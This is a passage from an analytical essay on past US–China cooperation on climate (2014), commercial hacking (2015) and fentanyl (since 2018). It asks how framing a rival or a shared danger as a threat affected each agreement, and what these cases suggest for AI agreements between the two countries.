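Smog is a better candidate. One study Goodell cites linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010, and much of that pollution came from the coal that also produced China's carbon dioxide. The Diplomat (2024) says the political trouble over smog gave American negotiators the opening they needed. Xie told his interviewer that if China kept growing in the old way, "with smog already this bad", the whole society would be discontented. He also repeated Xi's remark that China wanted to cut emissions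 for its own sake, not because others demanded it.

The American negotiators understood this, so they tried to convince Chinese leaders that lower emissions would bring cleaner air and, with it, more political stability for the regime. Max Baucus, the American ambassador, told Goodell that China's leaders would have "a social revolt on their hands" if they failed to deal with the pollution. This argument also appeals to a threat, but the threat is to the Communist Party's hold on power. If alarm moved China's leaders, it was more likely alarm about unrest in Chinese cities than about the fate of humanity.

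Prestige probably also helped. A Chinese observer told Goodell that the deal was like a trophy Xi had acquired to look like the leader of a great power. China was also hosting the summit and wanted something big to announce.

The US Senate had abandoned a climate bill in 2010. After his re-election in 2012, Obama returned to climate policy with regulations that needed no vote in Congress. Politico described the deal with China as perhaps a key part of his legacy. China's promise also gave him an answer to his opponents' favourite argument, that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing.

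These domestic reasons explain the targets fairly well. China had already set its non-fossil goal internally, and the American target was based on what the president could do under existing law and through further executive action. Governments were also due to submit targets for the Paris conference by early 2015, so the two countries would probably have published similar numbers within months. Domestic reasons explain less well why the two presidents announced the targets together. The joint announcement also sent a signal to other countries, and Stern thinks it was the most important event on the way to Paris, where more than 180 countries brought their own targets. He was the announcement's chief American author, so he is not a neutral judge, but Indian and other observers said similar things at the time.

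The idea of climate danger is harder to remove from the story altogether. A president can build a legacy on climate policy only if many people think warming is dangerous, and the Paris conference existed because governments had accepted since 1992 that it was. A counterfactual in which nobody believes in the danger, but Obama still wants the legacy and the conference still takes place, is not cotenable. China would have had smog however people described the climate, so the Chinese half of the deal depends less on the shared-danger framing than the American half does.

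### Why the case may not transfer to AI

A country that cuts its emissions faster than its rival wins no decisive advantage over it. Many American officials believe that the first country to build the most powerful AI would win one, whether or not they are right. Some notation makes the difference clearer. Suppose a country's restraint costs it $c$, brings it benefits at home worth $d$ (such as cleaner air), and reduces a shared danger by an amount worth $g$ to each of the two countries. Restraint then pays whatever the other country does, as long as

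$$d + g > c.$$

The negotiators of 2014 chose pledges that roughly met this condition. China wanted less coal smoke in any case, and the Americans offered what US law allowed. Let $r$ be the advantage that a country expects to lose to its rival by holding back. The condition then becomes $d + g > c + r$. If leaders think $r$ is enormous, no plausible benefit at home will make restraint attractive unless they have a guarantee that the other side is holding back too. Race framing could do harm by raising leaders' estimate of $r$.

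For some AI measures $r$ is small. Testing models before release and requiring companies to report protect a country from accidents whatever its rival does, much as scrubbing a smokestack does. The value of capping the size of training runs depends more on the rival, at least for anyone who believes in a decisive lead. The climate case may therefore be a fair guide to testing and reporting but a poor one to training caps.

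There was a contest in climate too, since China and the United States competed to sell solar panels and batteries. American conservatives attacked the deal because it seemed to favour a rival. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it a swindle, and the incoming Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, called it an "unrealistic plan", as the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014) reported. This opposition helps to explain why Obama chose a voluntary announcement that needed no vote. That gives some support to the weak form of the blocking view, in which hostility towards the rival keeps agreements shallow. But McConnell was fighting the power-plant rules anyway, and the opposition might have been about as strong if China had been a friendly country. The commercial race was also less harmful than an AI race could be, because competition to make cheaper solar panels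 lowers emissions, whereas competition to release stronger models may increase the danger.

Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns, without entering its factories. American and Chinese officials already had a joint project on managing emissions data. A peak in emissions is visible only after several years of decline, but that delay was acceptable with a deadline 16 years away. Outsiders have no comparable way to check an AI developer's safety testing, and a dangerous model could be finished and copied within months.

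Goodell notes that the targets were nowhere near enough to keep warming below 2°C, the limit the presidents mentioned in their announcement. Negotiators got agreement by asking each side for little more than it was willing to do alone, and an AI agreement on the same model might leave the largest risks unaddressed.

### Suspension, revival and withdrawal

For about two years the cooperation deepened. In September 2015 the presidents described climate as "a new pillar in their bilateral relationship" (USC US-China Institute, *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, 2015). When they met in Paris that November, Stern recalls, Xi called it a "bright spot". In 2014 the political scientist David Victor had wondered whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". The answer came in 2017, when Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the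 Paris Agreement. His administration also rolled back the power-plant rules.

Stern says that the power sector met its emissions goal regardless, because the economy was already moving that way. Although this covers only one sector and not the economy-wide target of 26–28%, it suggests that the American effort depended little on cooperation with China, or even on the rule that had given Obama's negotiators their leverage.

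Joe Biden made Kerry his climate envoy, and Kerry resumed working with Xie. In August 2022 China suspended the climate talks as one of eight countermeasures to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Kerry said that the suspension "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world", and Xie replied that Washington was fully responsible, according to Dahe (2022). Neither the climate nor the way anyone described it had changed that week. Beijing may even have chosen to suspend the climate talks because Washington cared about them and would feel the loss.

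The episode supports the symptom view, with one qualification. The two governments reached the 2014 deal when their relationship was already on "a downhill slide", as the China scholar Orville Schell put it. Rivalry did not prevent that agreement, but it later cut off the talks. Stern remembers relations in the Obama years as much less strained than in 2024, so the rivalry may have grown too strong for a shared interest in the climate to keep the talks going.

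Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in Bali in November 2022, about three months after the suspension. In late 2023 the two countries issued the Sunnylands Statement. Stern singles out its provisions on methane, which is about 80 times as potent as carbon dioxide but much shorter-lived. Cutting methane can therefore slow warming quickly. A year later he thought China had not moved enough on methane. Kerry left his post in early 2024, and in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump again ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Stern had predicted this, and he expected cooperation to continue only between states and cities and in meetings of former officials.

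China's suspension came from a dispute over Taiwan and the American withdrawals came from a change of party in Washington, so different language about the climate would probably not have prevented them. Stronger securitization might have bound later presidents more tightly if it had persuaded both American parties, but a decade of warnings had not done that. Cooperation through normal politics seems to last as long as each government has its own reasons for it, and joint work seems to stop first. Power plants and solar farms kept operating while the diplomats weren't speaking. An AI incident channel has no domestic part that could continue in the same way, because it works only if both governments are willing to answer.

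## The US–China agreement on commercial hacking of 2015

Ten months after the climate announcement, Obama and Xi reached another agreement in very different circumstances. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Nobody presented such theft as a danger the two countries shared. American officials had accused China of it for more than two years, and Beijing had denied it.

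### What the promise covered

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) contains the promise that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covers only theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Xi repeated the promise at his joint press conference with Obama, though the interpreter's English version does not include the commercial condition.

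That condition was an American idea. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial IP Theft*, writes that Washington accepted spying for national security but not on behalf of companies. He says that no Chinese leader had recognized this distinction before and that neither president explained where the line was. An analysis in The Cipher Brief calls the distinction alien to Chinese leaders because the state controls the most important parts of China's economy.

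The two governments also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to open a hotline for disputes about requests for help. The package therefore combined a joint statement, a communication channel and limits on what each government could do, but it included no agreed way of checking compliance. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, China reported that the hotline was running in August 2016, eleven months after the summit. By that standard, the AI incident channel was not unusually late in November 2026, two months after it was agreed.

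### The pressure before the summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that blamed years of corporate theft on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Its evidence included the hackers' use of the army's own network to visit their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). Obama planned to raise the subject with Xi that June, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking weakened his position. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. China warned that the indictments endangered cooperation.

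In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. Beattie (2015), in *US Preparing Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese Cybertheft*, notes that the order declared a "national emergency", which American presidents routinely do to impose sanctions. Still, this comes close to the full sequence that securitization theory describes: a claimed threat, an audience in Congress and business that largely accepted the claim, and new powers for the government.

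In mid-2015 the US government also disclosed that hackers had taken about 22 million records from its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Obama made Chinese hacking a policy priority after this breach, which officials blamed on Beijing. However, the breach was ordinary spying by Washington's own standards, and the September agreement would not have forbidden it. The blog emptywheel (2015) observed that American intelligence officials did not call it an attack, because the United States does the same to China.

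The threat of sanctions became specific at the end of August, when newspapers reported that officials were preparing "unprecedented" measures against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) reports that an all-night meeting produced "substantial agreement" and that the administration put the sanctions on hold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, Obama was still calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September.

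The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that the threat of sanctions "seemed to have worked". The timing supports this, because Obama had been raising the issue with Xi since their first summit in 2013 without getting such a promise. But an official told Reuters that Washington wanted to avoid spoiling the visit, so both sides had a reason to settle. Obama kept the sanctions available and asked at the press conference whether words would be "followed by actions".

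### A decline that began too early

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, a security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, using its own investigations, its monitoring service and data from its customers' equipment. It found 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and 80 were spread over 25 other countries.

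FireEye charted active compromises by month without printing the values, so published readings of the chart differ. MIT Technology Review puts the peak at just over 70 in September 2013, while FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014. Both describe a steep fall, to about 10 by the time of the summit and fewer than five in May 2016.

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, said that China appeared to be keeping its promise and cited a 90% fall over two years, though about 15 months of that period came before the promise. FireEye itself dated the decline from mid-2014 and called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

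A simple before-and-after comparison gives the agreement credit for a fall that was already happening. The better question is whether the numbers fell further than the earlier trend would have taken them. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated monthly values from FireEye's chart. He read about 35 active compromises in December 2014, 15 in August 2015, 10 in September 2015 and 3 in May 2016. If the count had kept falling at the same percentage rate as between December and August, the figure for May 2016 would have been

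$$15 \times \left(\frac{15}{35}\right)^{9/8} \approx 6.$$

By this estimate, the agreement reduced compromises by about three a month, but the figure depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the same two points falls by 2.5 a month and reaches zero in February 2016, which would absurdly imply that the agreement kept some hacking going.

Chua concludes that the agreement accelerated and steadied a decline that had already begun. He notes that the count fell by 57% in the nine months to August 2015 and by 70% in the nine months from September. This is suggestive, but the second decline was from about ten cases to three, so a few undiscovered intrusions would erase the difference between the two. The greater steadiness is even weaker evidence, because a count of about five cannot swing by ten from month to month.

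The chart's monthly counts of around 60 add up to more than 262 within five months, so FireEye must have counted a long intrusion in every month it lasted. The line can therefore fall because defenders threw hackers out, even if the hackers were trying as hard as before. The counts for the last few months are probably too low, since investigators often find an intrusion long after it begins. And if Beijing had moved the work to teams that FireEye had not yet linked to China, the chart would leave them out.

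Other evidence makes it likely that some of the decline was real. The director of the National Security Agency, who had sources that FireEye lacked, testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking had fallen. FireEye also had little commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced that August that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the decline in Chinese hacking.

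The security company CrowdStrike at first disagreed. The Diplomat (2017) reports that the company detected at least seven Chinese attacks on American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the agreement. By late 2016, according to Chua, CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch had accepted that the hacking had declined and called it the biggest success in the field in 30 years.

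Private companies thus supplied much of the public evidence about the agreement. They could do so because the thefts took place on their customers' networks, whereas AI development takes place inside the developer's own data centres. Even a defender who watches hackers copy a file can't see who will use it. FireEye found hackers collecting data on navigation software, which could serve an airline or a missile programme, and said such cases were hard to classify without knowing the end use.

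### Why China may have hacked less

Domestic changes in China could have reduced hacking without American pressure. Xi had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, and some commercial hacking looks like officers earning money on the side. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernize its army and reduce corruption. He thought the loss was small for China as a whole but huge for the companies and army units that had profited from the hacking.

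Xi was also bringing military hacking under central control. The largest step, creating the Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015. That was too late to have started the decline, though it may have helped keep the numbers low. The anti-corruption campaign and the indictment of May 2014 fit the start of the decline better, but the two came so close together that the chart can't show which mattered more.

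Chinese hackers may also have become better at hiding. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thinks that China moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers copied everything and sorted it later, to more precise theft. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, imagined that the hackers were ordered to steal only what was worth stealing, and to do it less obviously. Chua objects that one known Chinese group was still using old techniques in 2016, but a group that researchers can still follow is weak evidence about groups that have learned to hide. Segal adds that hackers may have changed targets, citing a report by the Russian company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

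These explanations change the agreement's causal role. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye said the deal was "feasible to them because they had already changed direction". If so, the decline in hacking helped to cause the agreement. American pressure may also have caused both, by making the thefts embarrassing in 2014 and a promise convenient in 2015. Or China may have cut back because it expected to negotiate. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected Beijing had arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

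### Accusations of breach

In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the agreement. The claim was part of the report that prepared the way for Donald Trump's tariffs, so the agency had an interest in finding a violation. The State Department was more cautious that July and said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

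The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a less partial source, reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 review that Segal describes. The review drew on public reports and on interviews with officials and security companies, and found that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. Neither Australia nor Germany was imposing tariffs like Trump's, so the renewed hacking was probably not just retaliation for the trade war.

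Burke offers several possible reasons why the promise did not last. China may never have meant to keep it for long, or Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Chinese officials may also have decided that stealing technology with both civilian and military uses counted as national security work. Burke thinks American policy made that conclusion easier to reach, because the Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security. By that reasoning, stealing industrial secrets looks like the national security spying that the agreement allowed.

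### An agreement under accusation

As in 1963, hostile language about the rival did not prevent an agreement, and this one went further than the hotline because it limited what each government could do. The case fairly strongly favours the enabling view of why China made the promise. Without the accusations, China would have had little reason to renounce a practice it denied, and the two governments might have settled for the general norms of state behaviour that a UN expert group had proposed that July. But alarm alone had not been enough in 2013. The threat language seems to have helped mainly by making sanctions believable, which is closer to coercion than to two leaders recognising a danger.

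The case provides much less evidence about whether the agreement changed what China did. Xi's reforms, the fear of exposure and the promise itself may each have been enough to cause the decline in visible hacking. The later breaches fit the symptom view reasonably well, since relations were worsening at the same time, but they are also consistent with China having only paused its hacking.

The comparison with AI is also limited because Obama objected to a particular practice in 2015, and China could satisfy him by stopping it or appearing to. Race framing treats China's progress in AI as the threat, and Beijing could satisfy that objection only by agreeing to fall behind. An American demand that China stop stealing AI models would be much closer to the 2015 case.

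The strongest support for the blocking view is the way the agreement eroded. If Burke is right, broader talk of national security weakened an existing promise by blurring the distinction it rested on. This problem would be worse for AI, because the same model can write a company's software and find weaknesses in a military network.

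## Cooperation on fentanyl since 2018

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that two milligrams can kill. It once reached American users largely as a finished drug mailed from China, but Mexican cartels now make most of it from Chinese chemicals called precursors, which often have ordinary industrial uses. Since 2018 China has agreed to restrict the trade, stopped cooperating, and agreed again. Fentanyl allows several before-and-after comparisons, while the 2015 hacking agreement allowed only one, because American language about China's role grew harsher and milder at different times while the countries and the problem stayed the same.

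The danger is also very unequal. Fentanyl has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, while the Chinese embassy in Mexico, quoted in SDP Noticias' *El fentanilo no empieza en México* (2026), says that seizures in China are measured in grams. In the climate case, restraint paid when its benefits at home ($d$) and the reduction in a shared danger ($g$) exceeded its cost ($c$). For China both benefits are small here, so cooperation probably needs something extra, a payment $s$ from Washington:

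$$d + g + s > c.$$

China also loses little when it stops.

### A promise and a blacklist, 2018–2020

In December 2018, at a dinner during the G20 summit in Buenos Aires, Xi promised Trump that China would control fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Without class-wide control, chemists can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the new one legally. At the same dinner, Trump postponed a planned tariff increase. China's control took effect on 1 May 2019, and nine days later Trump raised the tariffs anyway. *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that China was the first country to control the whole class.

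China therefore kept its promise while the trade truce was collapsing. But traffickers moved from selling finished fentanyl to selling its precursors, which the 2019 control didn't cover.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on its Entity List, an export blacklist that kept most American goods from the institute. The listing was for alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities, according to a Reuters report in FBC News' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023). China's ambassador, Qin Gang, called it "shocking" that Washington would sanction an institute he described as essential to the work the US wanted done. The Chinese Foreign Ministry claimed that the listing had seriously hindered China's fentanyl monitoring (Global Times, 2023). A forensic laboratory could plausibly suffer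 from losing American equipment, but China had an obvious interest in exaggerating the harm, and it didn't formally suspend cooperation for another two years.

### The Taiwan visit of August 2022

China suspended cooperation with the United States on drug control on 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This was one of eight countermeasures. Four others cancelled or suspended military and climate talks, and the remaining three suspended cooperation on transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

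None of these subjects concerned Taiwan. Beijing seems to have chosen work that Washington wanted and that China could drop with little loss to itself, and the eight measures did not affect American trade. Neither harsher language about drugs nor the sweeping chip controls can explain the timing, because no new American accusation about fentanyl preceded the suspension and the controls came two months after it.

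China kept working on the same chemicals with Mexico, which had not offended it over Taiwan. La Opinión's *México y China acuerdan rastrear químicos y reforzar controles para frenar precursores* (2026) reports that a joint Mexican–Chinese group on precursors first met in October 2023, a month before the Woodside summit. This is decent evidence that the obstacle was the quarrel with Washington, not reluctance to discuss precursors. The group was modest, though, and held its third meeting only in November 2026.

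Meanwhile the United States acted alone. In June 2023 two employees of Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a Chinese chemical company, were caught in Fiji after trying to sell three tonnes of precursors to an American informant. El Diario de Sonora's *Embajadas de EE. UU. y China en México cruzan mensajes* (2026) reports that they later received prison terms of 15 and 25 years.

### What Washington paid in 2023

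At Woodside on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drugs and to open AI talks. The next day the Commerce Department took the police institute off the blacklist. The legal notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason for the removal and does not mention fentanyl. Its docket number begins with 231114, so officials had probably prepared it by the day before the summit. The committee that manages the list can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so this kind of measure is easier to impose than to give up in a negotiation.

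The State Department was more open, with its spokesman, Matthew Miller, saying that conversations with China had made clear the listing was "a barrier to achieving cooperation", according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing warns companies against selling equipment, precursors for fentanyl*. A Commerce official, Matthew Axelrod, later told Congress that China had been "not willing" to cooperate until the institute came off the list, according to South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. He added that Chinese action had since led some companies to stop operating, though this did not mean Washington trusted China to keep its word.

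Beijing presented the exchange differently. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the Global Times that the Americans were acting to "rectify" past errors. China's narcotics commission said that Washington had removed two bodies from the Entity List, the institute and the National Narcotics Laboratory (Yang, 2023, *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'*). The American notice names only the institute, though the laboratory may have come under the same entry.

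China had stopped cooperating on fentanyl because of Taiwan and resumed in return for a concession on another issue. This was a fairly good bargain for Beijing and might encourage another suspension. A president who makes such a trade also faces criticism at home. In December 2023 four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, asked the Commerce Department to restore the listing, arguing that removing it would embolden China (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab* (2023)).

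The concession brought results. As the blacklisting ended, Beijing warned its companies about selling precursors and equipment. The joint working group first met in Beijing in January 2024. Senior officials met again that summer, reviewed recent arrests, and discussed money laundering and faster controls on new chemicals, according to the White House (2024). In September 2024 China put three fentanyl precursors under control. A UN commission had voted for international controls on the same three in March 2022, so China was partly doing what a drug treaty already required.

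### Tariffs and the Busan deal

On 1 February 2025, less than two weeks into his second term, Trump abandoned this approach. In the executive order *Imposing Duties To Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (White House, 2025), he accused China of "actively sustaining and expanding the business of poisoning our citizens". He claimed that the Communist Party had subsidized chemical companies to export fentanyl and its precursors, and that China could stop the trade but was unwilling to. He declared a national emergency over China's failure to act and put an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods, to be lifted once he judged that Beijing had done enough.

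This was rival-as-threat language, though the threat was a crime that China allegedly tolerated, not China's technological progress. China could meet the demand by policing its chemical industry, as it could meet Obama's in 2015 by curbing its hackers.

China retaliated with tariffs on American energy and published a defence of its drug record. On 3 March Trump doubled the fentanyl tariff to 20%, saying that China had "not taken adequate steps" (White House's *Further Amendment to Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025)). Even so, in July 2025, with the higher tariff in force, China placed controls on two more precursors and the nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. By then the two governments had a partial truce on their other tariffs.

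Trump and Xi made a wider deal at Busan at the end of October, and the official accounts of the fentanyl part become less ambitious with each step:

- In White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet, China promised to "halt the flow" of fentanyl precursors into the United States.
- In the order that carried out the deal, White House's *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), China promised to stop shipping "certain designated chemicals" to North America and to control exports of others worldwide.
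- In practice, China added 13 precursors to its export control list in November and named the United States, Mexico and Canada as destinations covered by the rules, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

Requiring permits for a list of chemicals falls far short of halting the flow, though Beijing can refuse the permits. In return, Trump cut the tariff back to 10%, effective 10 November, and reserved the right to change it if China did not do what it had promised.

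### A weapon of mass destruction, and a court ruling

Five weeks after the cut, the United States hardened its language again, but against a different target. On 15 December 2025, Trump (2025), in *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and ordered officials to use intelligence on weapons proliferation against traffickers. Kerry had called climate change a weapon of mass destruction figuratively, whereas Trump was giving an order to government departments. He blamed cartels, terrorist groups and criminal networks and did not mention China. By naming third parties as the threat, Trump moved towards the shared-danger framing, although the order only describes a danger to Americans.

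The tariffs did not last much longer. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the emergency powers law of 1977 does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Three lower courts had already ruled against tariffs imposed under this law. The majority did not dispute that drug trafficking was a grave threat. In the terms of securitization theory, Trump had declared a threat and claimed an extraordinary measure, and the Court was an audience with the power to reject that measure and did so.

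Trump ended the fentanyl tariffs the same day but left the declared emergency in force (White House's *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026)). He also announced new 10% duties under a trade law, according to EY's *Presidential Proclamation imposing 10 percent duties, and other actions* (2026). The new duties were officially meant to correct a payments imbalance, so China could no longer get a tariff reduction under the 2025 order by controlling precursors.

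The court's ruling is an unusually useful test of the enabling view because it removed the fentanyl tariff for reasons unrelated to China's behaviour. If that tariff had been the main reason China cooperated, cooperation should have weakened after February, but it grew. Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) reported that China added three precursors to its export list for North America in May and widened the list to 18 chemicals in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. China also put controls on the orphines, another class of dangerous drugs. The bargain over the fentanyl tariff had ended, but some pressure remained because Trump could still threaten other tariffs.

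Police contacts increased as well. The FBI and China's police ministry set up a drug working group in January 2026, and in February an older intelligence exchange held its 11th meeting since 2002. In August, in the year's best-publicized joint case, Chinese police arrested 21 people after an American tip. The White House presented the arrests as action against suppliers of drug producers in North America, but Xinhua's account shows that the chemicals were for synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl. Some of these cannabinoids reached inmates in American prisons.

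### What the two governments say now

In September 2026 the United States welcomed the control of orphines, noted the two newest export controls and urged China to make such restrictions permanent, according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It also encouraged maximum sentences for the 21 suspects, "including the death penalty where applicable". China's list of summit results, published by Xinhua, says that cooperation against drugs "has produced visible outcomes". In Shenzhen in November, Xi said this cooperation could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Global Times (2026). Under that condition, Beijing could suspend cooperation if it feels that Washington has failed to show respect.

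The accusations continued that same week, while the presidents were meeting in Shenzhen. The American embassy in Mexico said that fentanyl's main ingredients come mostly from China. The Chinese embassy replied that American regulatory failures and drug abuse had caused the crisis, and accused the American embassy of slander. The Chinese commentary on the August arrests makes a similar point more politely, saying that many joint cases began with American requests. Beijing presents its help as goodwill towards a country that it says caused its own drug problem.

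### Supply and overdose deaths

Fewer than 40,000 Americans died of synthetic-opioid overdoses in 2025, about half the 2022 record, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation that El Diario de Sonora summarizes. The same report says it is unclear whether controls on precursor exports contributed to the decline.

The timing of the decline in deaths is inconclusive. Deaths began to fall around the middle of 2023, when China was still refusing to cooperate, so the resumption of cooperation cannot have started the decline. They fell fastest in 2024, to about 48,000, which is more consistent with an effect of the working group than of the 2025 tariffs. China's large set of export controls came in November 2025 and could have affected only the last weeks of that year's count. Trump's February 2025 order attributed 75,000 deaths a year to fentanyl, a figure close to the peak and already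 out of date.

The fentanyl supply may have weakened. American government laboratories found a potentially lethal dose in about five of every ten counterfeit pills they tested in 2024, down from seven in 2023. Chinese controls on precursors could have caused this, but so could pressure on the Mexican cartels, a war inside the Sinaloa cartel or a change in what dealers mix into the drug. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and the earlier deaths of many of the people at greatest risk would both lower the number of overdose deaths even if supply did not change.

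Chinese controls can also take effect without stopping the trade. John Wojcik of TRM Labs, a company that traces illicit payments, says the traffickers' business model is basically unchanged, because they sell uncontrolled chemicals that buyers can combine into opioids. The Chinese commentary describes the same problem: when one ingredient is banned, criminals switch to chemicals used earlier in production. Judging whether cooperation worked would require knowing how much fentanyl would have been made without each control, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

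### What the cooperation followed

How much China cooperated is easier to establish than whether cooperation saved lives.

| Period | What China did | American language about China's role | Relations as a whole | What Washington gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 – May 2019 | Controlled all fentanyl-type drugs | Critical, during a trade war | Poor, with a truce at a summit | A delay in tariffs |
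| August 2022 – November 2023 | Suspended cooperation | No marked change beforehand | Very poor after the Taiwan visit | Nothing |
| November 2023 – 2024 | Joined a working group, made arrests, controlled three precursors | Milder | Under repair after a summit | Removal of the institute from the blacklist |
| February – October 2025 | Retaliated, then controlled two precursors and the nitazenes | Harshest of the series | Trade war, then partial truce | Nothing on fentanyl |
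| November 2025 | Restricted exports of 13 precursors | Accusations not withdrawn | Truce at a summit | Half of the fentanyl tariff |
| 2026 | Restricted five more precursors, worked with the FBI | Order blames cartels; embassy blames China | Warmest in some years | No specific trade; a court ended the tariff |

Of the possible explanations, framing matches the pattern of cooperation least well. China introduced its largest set of export controls nine months after the harshest American accusation, and the longest break in cooperation began without any change in how Americans talked about fentanyl.

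Concessions and the state of the relationship are harder to separate, because the restarts of 2018, 2023 and 2025 each came at a meeting of the presidents and with an American concession. But in August 2022 China stopped cooperating when relations broke down over Taiwan, although Washington had not withdrawn any concession on drugs. In 2026 China did more although it could no longer earn a lower fentanyl tariff. Both cases favour the relationship as the explanation, and it tracks the cooperation best overall. Concessions come second, and they explain the terms of each restart better than its timing.

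The comparison covers only six periods, however, and could become circular if good relations were judged partly by cooperation on drugs. Judging relations by independent signs, such as presidential meetings and open military contacts, gives the same ranking. The 2026 summits also included wider trade concessions, which may have partly taken the place of a specific concession for cooperation on drugs.

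The series supports the symptom view more clearly than the earlier cases do. It also gives the enabling view some support, because Trump used emergency language to create a tariff that he then traded for controls at Busan. China might have adopted some of those controls anyway, as it did in 2024 without such threats, but perhaps not 13 at once.

The blacklist is the best evidence for the blocking view. American officials testified that it stood in the way of cooperation, and China did more after the United States removed it. Axelrod was defending the concession to a sceptical committee, so he had reason to describe it as necessary, but his account matches what China had been saying since before the summit. The obstacle here was a legal restriction imposed over human rights, which softer speeches about fentanyl would not have removed.

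## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

Cooperation on fentanyl followed the general state of US–China relations more closely than it followed American language about drugs. The other cases differ from fentanyl in whom leaders blamed, what prompted the deal and how much each side gave up.

| Case | Named threat | Trigger | What each side gave | What could be checked | Level reached | How long it lasted |
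|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks, 2023–24 | The technology in the talks; the rival in American chip policy | A summit to repair relations | A meeting, then one principle on nuclear decisions | Nothing | Official talks, then barely a joint statement | Talks lapsed after 14 months |
| AI agreements, 2026 | The technology and the rival | Alarm over the Mythos model, during a thaw | Promises to talk and to report incidents | Whether the channel opens, but not whether reports are complete | Joint statement; incident channel agreed but not open | Two months old in late November |
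| Hotline, 1963 | The rival, and war by mistake | Cuban Missile Crisis | The cost of the equipment | Whether the line worked | Emergency channel with no duty to report | Still operating |
| Climate, 2014 | The climate | Smog, the coming Paris conference and Obama's legacy | Targets close to existing plans | Emissions, estimated from fuel use | Joint statement with numbers | About two and a half years, then partial revivals |
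| Commercial hacking, 2015 | The rival's hackers | A threat of sanctions before a summit | China renounced a practice it denied; the US held back sanctions | Intrusions that security companies noticed | Joint statement of limits, without agreed checks | Clear or probable breaches by 2018 |
| Fentanyl, since 2018 | China's tolerance of the trade; later the cartels | Summits, usually with an American concession | China controlled chemicals; the US eased tariffs and a blacklisting | Published controls and arrests, but not the total flow | Official talks and national controls, without agreed checks | On and off, with a 15-month break |

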